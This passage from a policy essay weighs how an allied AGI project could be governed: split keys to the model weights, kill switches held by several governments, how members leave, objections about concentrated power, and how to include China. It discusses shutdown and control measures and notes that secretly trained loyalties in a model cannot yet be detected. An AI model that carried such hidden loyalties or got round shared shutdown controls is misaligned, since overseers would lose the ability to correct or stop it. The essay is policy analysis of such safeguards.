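4. Any six points fix the curve and reveal the key. Five points fit every possible key equally well, so five founders together learn nothing.

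Opening a stored copy would take six shares of the key. The United States could not do this by itself, but six allies could, so they could continue if the United States left the project. Keeping encrypted backups in several countries would add little risk of theft, because a thief would need the six shares as well as the file.

The protection is weaker while the model is running, because the chips have to decrypt the weights to use them. Soldiers who took over a working data center might copy the weights from the chips' memory. To prevent that, the chips would have to hide the weights even from their operators, and six founders would have to approve each renewal of the expiring key. Forethought proposes splitting the weights only if it is technically feasible, and nobody has shown that it would work at this scale against a government that owned the building.

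### Who can switch it off

Forethought would give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches, mainly in case the United States took full control of the data centers after creating AGI. The treaty would need to specify how many leaders must act together to use them. If one is enough, a nervous or hacked government could shut down a service that all the others rely on. If the number is high, the United States could block a shutdown by pressuring a few allies.

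A rough calculation shows how much the choice matters. Suppose each of the nine founders has a 2 percent chance per year of using its switch wrongly or losing control of it to hackers, and each of the eight allies has a 50 percent chance of acting if the United States seizes the project.

| Founders needed | Chance of a wrongful shutdown in a year | Chance that allies stop an American takeover |
|---|---|---|
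| One | 17 percent | More than 99 percent |
| Two | 1.3 percent | 96 percent |
| Three | 0.06 percent | 86 percent |
| Six | Almost zero | 14 percent |

A threshold of two or three governments looks far better than one or six. The figures assume that each government decides independently, which is too optimistic. American pressure could frighten all eight allies at once, and one hacker might find a flaw common to every switch. The pooled-chip design's threshold of about 30 percent would mean three of nine founders.

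A switch is also useless if the host can remove it. An expiring key avoids this problem, because a host that cut the cables would disable its own machines.

### When an ally leaves or changes government

Past weapons programs suggest that an ally should not hold a copy of an AGI's weights. In 2019, the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 program for buying a Russian air-defense system. By its own account, Turkey had already paid about $1.4 billion, but its first jets were still in the United States. Iran kept the F-14 fighters it had bought from the United States before its 1979 revolution. A shortage of spare parts grounded many of them, but no such shortage would limit a hostile new government that inherited an AGI's weights.

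Allies should therefore hold shares of the key that decrypts the model's weights and have a say in shutdowns, but have no copy they could run alone. If a country left, the others could re-encrypt the weights with a new key and destroy the old copies, which would make the departing country's share useless. Chips on its territory would be harder to recover, so the alliance would need to be able to disable them remotely. The alliance could refund the country's investment in installments as long as the country respected the ban on superintelligence.

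An ally should keep its place after an election, even if the new government is unfriendly, as long as it follows the rules. If a few members declared that a coup had happened, however, the treaty could immediately suspend that country's share of the key and its shut-off rights, and require a vote of all the others within days to confirm the suspension.

The hardest case is a change in US policy. British scientists worked on the American atomic bomb, and in 1943 the two governments agreed that neither would use it without the other's consent. Belfield recalls that after the war the United States shut Britain and Canada out of decisions and denied them the bomb. Congress ended most of the cooperation by law in 1946, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. An ally that gave up its own AGI in return for a president's promise could also be shut out of decisions and denied the technology.

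Under the Intelsat design, the other founders would still have enough shares to unlock the model, and half of the chips to run it on. But the company that built the model would probably be American, so the other founders might struggle to improve or repair it. That would matter less under a ban on superintelligence, because nobody would be allowed to improve the model very far.

### The objection from concentration of power

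Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who now works at OpenAI, made the best-known objection to a single permitted builder. He was responding to the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which proposed banning superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe. Ball argued that nobody could prove it safe without building it, so governments, which already have armies and police, would have to create a single approved institution to do so. He called this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence," according to Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing*.

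Ball (2026) explains the underlying worry in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, though he does not discuss a shared AGI project there. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, which gave ordinary people some bargaining power. If machines did the fighting and administration and produced the wealth, a government could do without that cooperation, and people could lose their influence even if they still voted. Ball proposes balancing powerful organizations against one another so that no small group can dominate the rest. He has an interest in the question, since OpenAI would lose much of its independence to a government monopoly, but his argument is still serious.

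The same danger exists abroad. The nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal have about 9 percent of the world's population but would own 67 percent of the project. India, with about 18 percent of the world's population, would receive a little over 0.9 percent of the profits unless it bought more shares.

The blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* collects several replies that Ball received at the time. One was that governments regularly ban unsafe products without concentrating power in one institution. The writer Scott Alexander asked why even Ball's version would be worse than doing nothing and leaving companies free to build superintelligence as soon as they could. Ball replied that he was concerned about the words "until proven safe" and would have stayed silent if the statement had called for a permanent ban.

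His objection therefore applies more strongly to an AGI monopoly than to the ban on superintelligence. Governments can forbid superintelligence without building anything, but reserving AGI for one project would create the monopoly he fears, even if that project never built superintelligence.

### Internal checks

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes safeguards for an AGI project under the US government. Congress would create a board of technical experts with the legal power to block a new training run or refuse an AI system wider permissions. Engineers as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and staff could object anonymously through a representative. One team would estimate the risk of catastrophe and another would manage it. Officials would also prepare for an attempt by insiders to seize power.

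These measures would work best against haste and carelessness, but a president who wanted to misuse AGI could try to replace the board. In March 2025, Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed a president to remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. An allied project could make its board harder to replace by letting each government appoint one member whom only that government could remove.

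Forethought also proposes requiring members to prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country or person. Changing that rule would take a two-thirds vote. The AI should then refuse if a general ordered it to help with a coup. But inspectors cannot yet reliably detect loyalties secretly trained into the model.

### Several developers

Belfield acknowledges that his proposed partnership could reduce the number of leading Western projects from perhaps four to one. Governments could instead license two or three developers under the same security rules. Each developer could test the others' systems, and no single company would be indispensable. Competition would also be less dangerous than today, because a ban on superintelligence would remove the reward for building it first.

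Having several developers would mean more sites to guard and more people with access to weights. Several American companies might also limit one another's power but not that of the American government, which could give orders to all of them, so at least one developer should be outside the United States. Private ownership is not a complete answer either. Ball himself told Wiblin in an interview that he worries about dangerous imbalances of power if AI companies come to be worth $50 trillion, about 40 percent of annual world output.

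### What shared shut-off rights would not stop

Shared switches are the strongest protection against a sudden takeover, because they do not depend on American courts or officials. They would protect much less against gradual abuse. Allied leaders would hesitate to shut down the best AI in their own hospitals because a president was using it to spy on Americans, and some of them might be using it to spy on their own citizens. Each country could reduce this risk by requiring its legislature or highest court to approve any use of AGI by the police or the army. The alliance could then cut off a government that went ahead without approval, while everyone else kept their access.

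### How the club would look to China

The alliance would promise to stop at AGI, but it would own the chips it needed to go further, and it would have the engineers and AI systems able to do the research. In nuclear policy, breakout time is how long a country would need to turn its civilian program into a bomb. The alliance's breakout time would be how long it needed to get from AGI to superintelligence. If that could be two months or less, as the AI Futures Project forecasts, China would have only that long to notice the broken promise and respond. Chinese leaders could easily conclude that the alliance was the bid for dominance that the ban is supposed to prevent, and they might turn to sabotage.

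Belfield accepts that China could feel threatened, but argues that including allies would help because a president could not easily persuade several governments in secret to join a surprise attack. The partners would also keep shared records of their training runs and could show some of them to Beijing. These are real advantages over a purely American project. Yet a bloc that held AGI and controlled most of the chip supply might frighten China more than the United States alone would. Belfield's view that an allied project would be more peaceful rests on judgment, since nobody has tried one.

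China would probably need its own inspectors at the allied site to be convinced, but their presence would expose the project to the spying that Belfield gives as his reason for excluding China.

### Three ways to include China

Forethought would invite China to buy shares, and it leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make this easier. But even if China bought all 23 percent on sale, the other shareholders would hold 77 percent and could outvote it on everything. In return for its shares, China would have to get permission for any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP. The MIRI draft offers China a veto, so China would have little reason to accept Forethought's terms.

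China could instead be an equal partner in one laboratory, as MAGIC would allow. Each side would then see everything the other did, which would be strong protection against a secret attempt at superintelligence. But this arrangement would also give Chinese and American intelligence agencies access to the same weights, and either country could copy them and leave.

A third option, close to Plan A, is to have one Chinese project and one allied project. Both would accept the same limit on their AI's ability, inspect each other, and have switches for each other's chips. Neither would hand over its model weights. This seems the most realistic of the three options, although AGI would no longer belong only to allies.

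The allies would lose their eight-month lead in any pact that included China, but that lead is less valuable than it seems. It is under 7 percent of a ten-year ban, and the allies could not use it to build superintelligence without breaking the ban themselves. The lead would matter greatly if the ban collapsed. The better argument for excluding China is that its government might use AGI to automate censorship and policing at home, which could keep one party in power for generations. An agreement could restrict exports of such systems, but China would be very unlikely to accept foreign limits on how it governs.

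### Allies first, then a bargain

Belfield puts agreements with adversaries last, after the allies have built a pilot project, expanded it and absorbed their remaining rivals. Several arguments support this order:

- A small group of friends can agree quickly. Forethought gives this as a reason for starting with few founders, and points to Intelsat as an example.
- The allies could test their inspections, split keys and switches on one another before relying on them against a rival.
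- A united bloc could offer or withhold nearly all of the world's advanced chips.
- If China refused every offer, the allies would at least have a guarded project with some limits on American power.

The main difficulty is that the allies would be least willing to bargain once they were furthest ahead. China would know this, so a promise to negotiate later would not reassure it. Meanwhile, it could hide chips and build its own industry, which would make any later ban harder to verify. Intelsat is a model for an allied project, but it also shows that a country outside the project could start a rival. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and founded its own network, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intersputnik did no harm, but a rival AGI project could restart the race if neither project were supervised.

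### A US–China agreement first

Scher and colleagues start with a coalition that the United States and China lead together. Neither country has AGI yet, so neither would have to give up a system that its army and economy depended on. Agreeing before AGI exists would also mean there were fewer hidden chips, and both governments could help write the rules for any later AGI project. An allied project that China had already agreed to inspect would look much less like a bid for dominance.

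This order could also mean waiting for an agreement that never comes, and China could prolong the talks while it caught up. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would fear a deal at their expense, and enforcing the ban would require their help to control the supply of chips. A two-country agreement would not by itself stop a president from using American AI against Americans.

The two approaches conflict less early on than later. Allies could start building secure sites and testing split keys and shut-off switches on today's models now, because either plan would require them. They should not train an AGI before offering China a project of its own on equal terms, with the inspections and the limit on ability written down in advance. The offer would need a deadline, and China would have to pause its largest training runs during the talks, because the allies could not hold back for long while a rival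 a few months behind continued.
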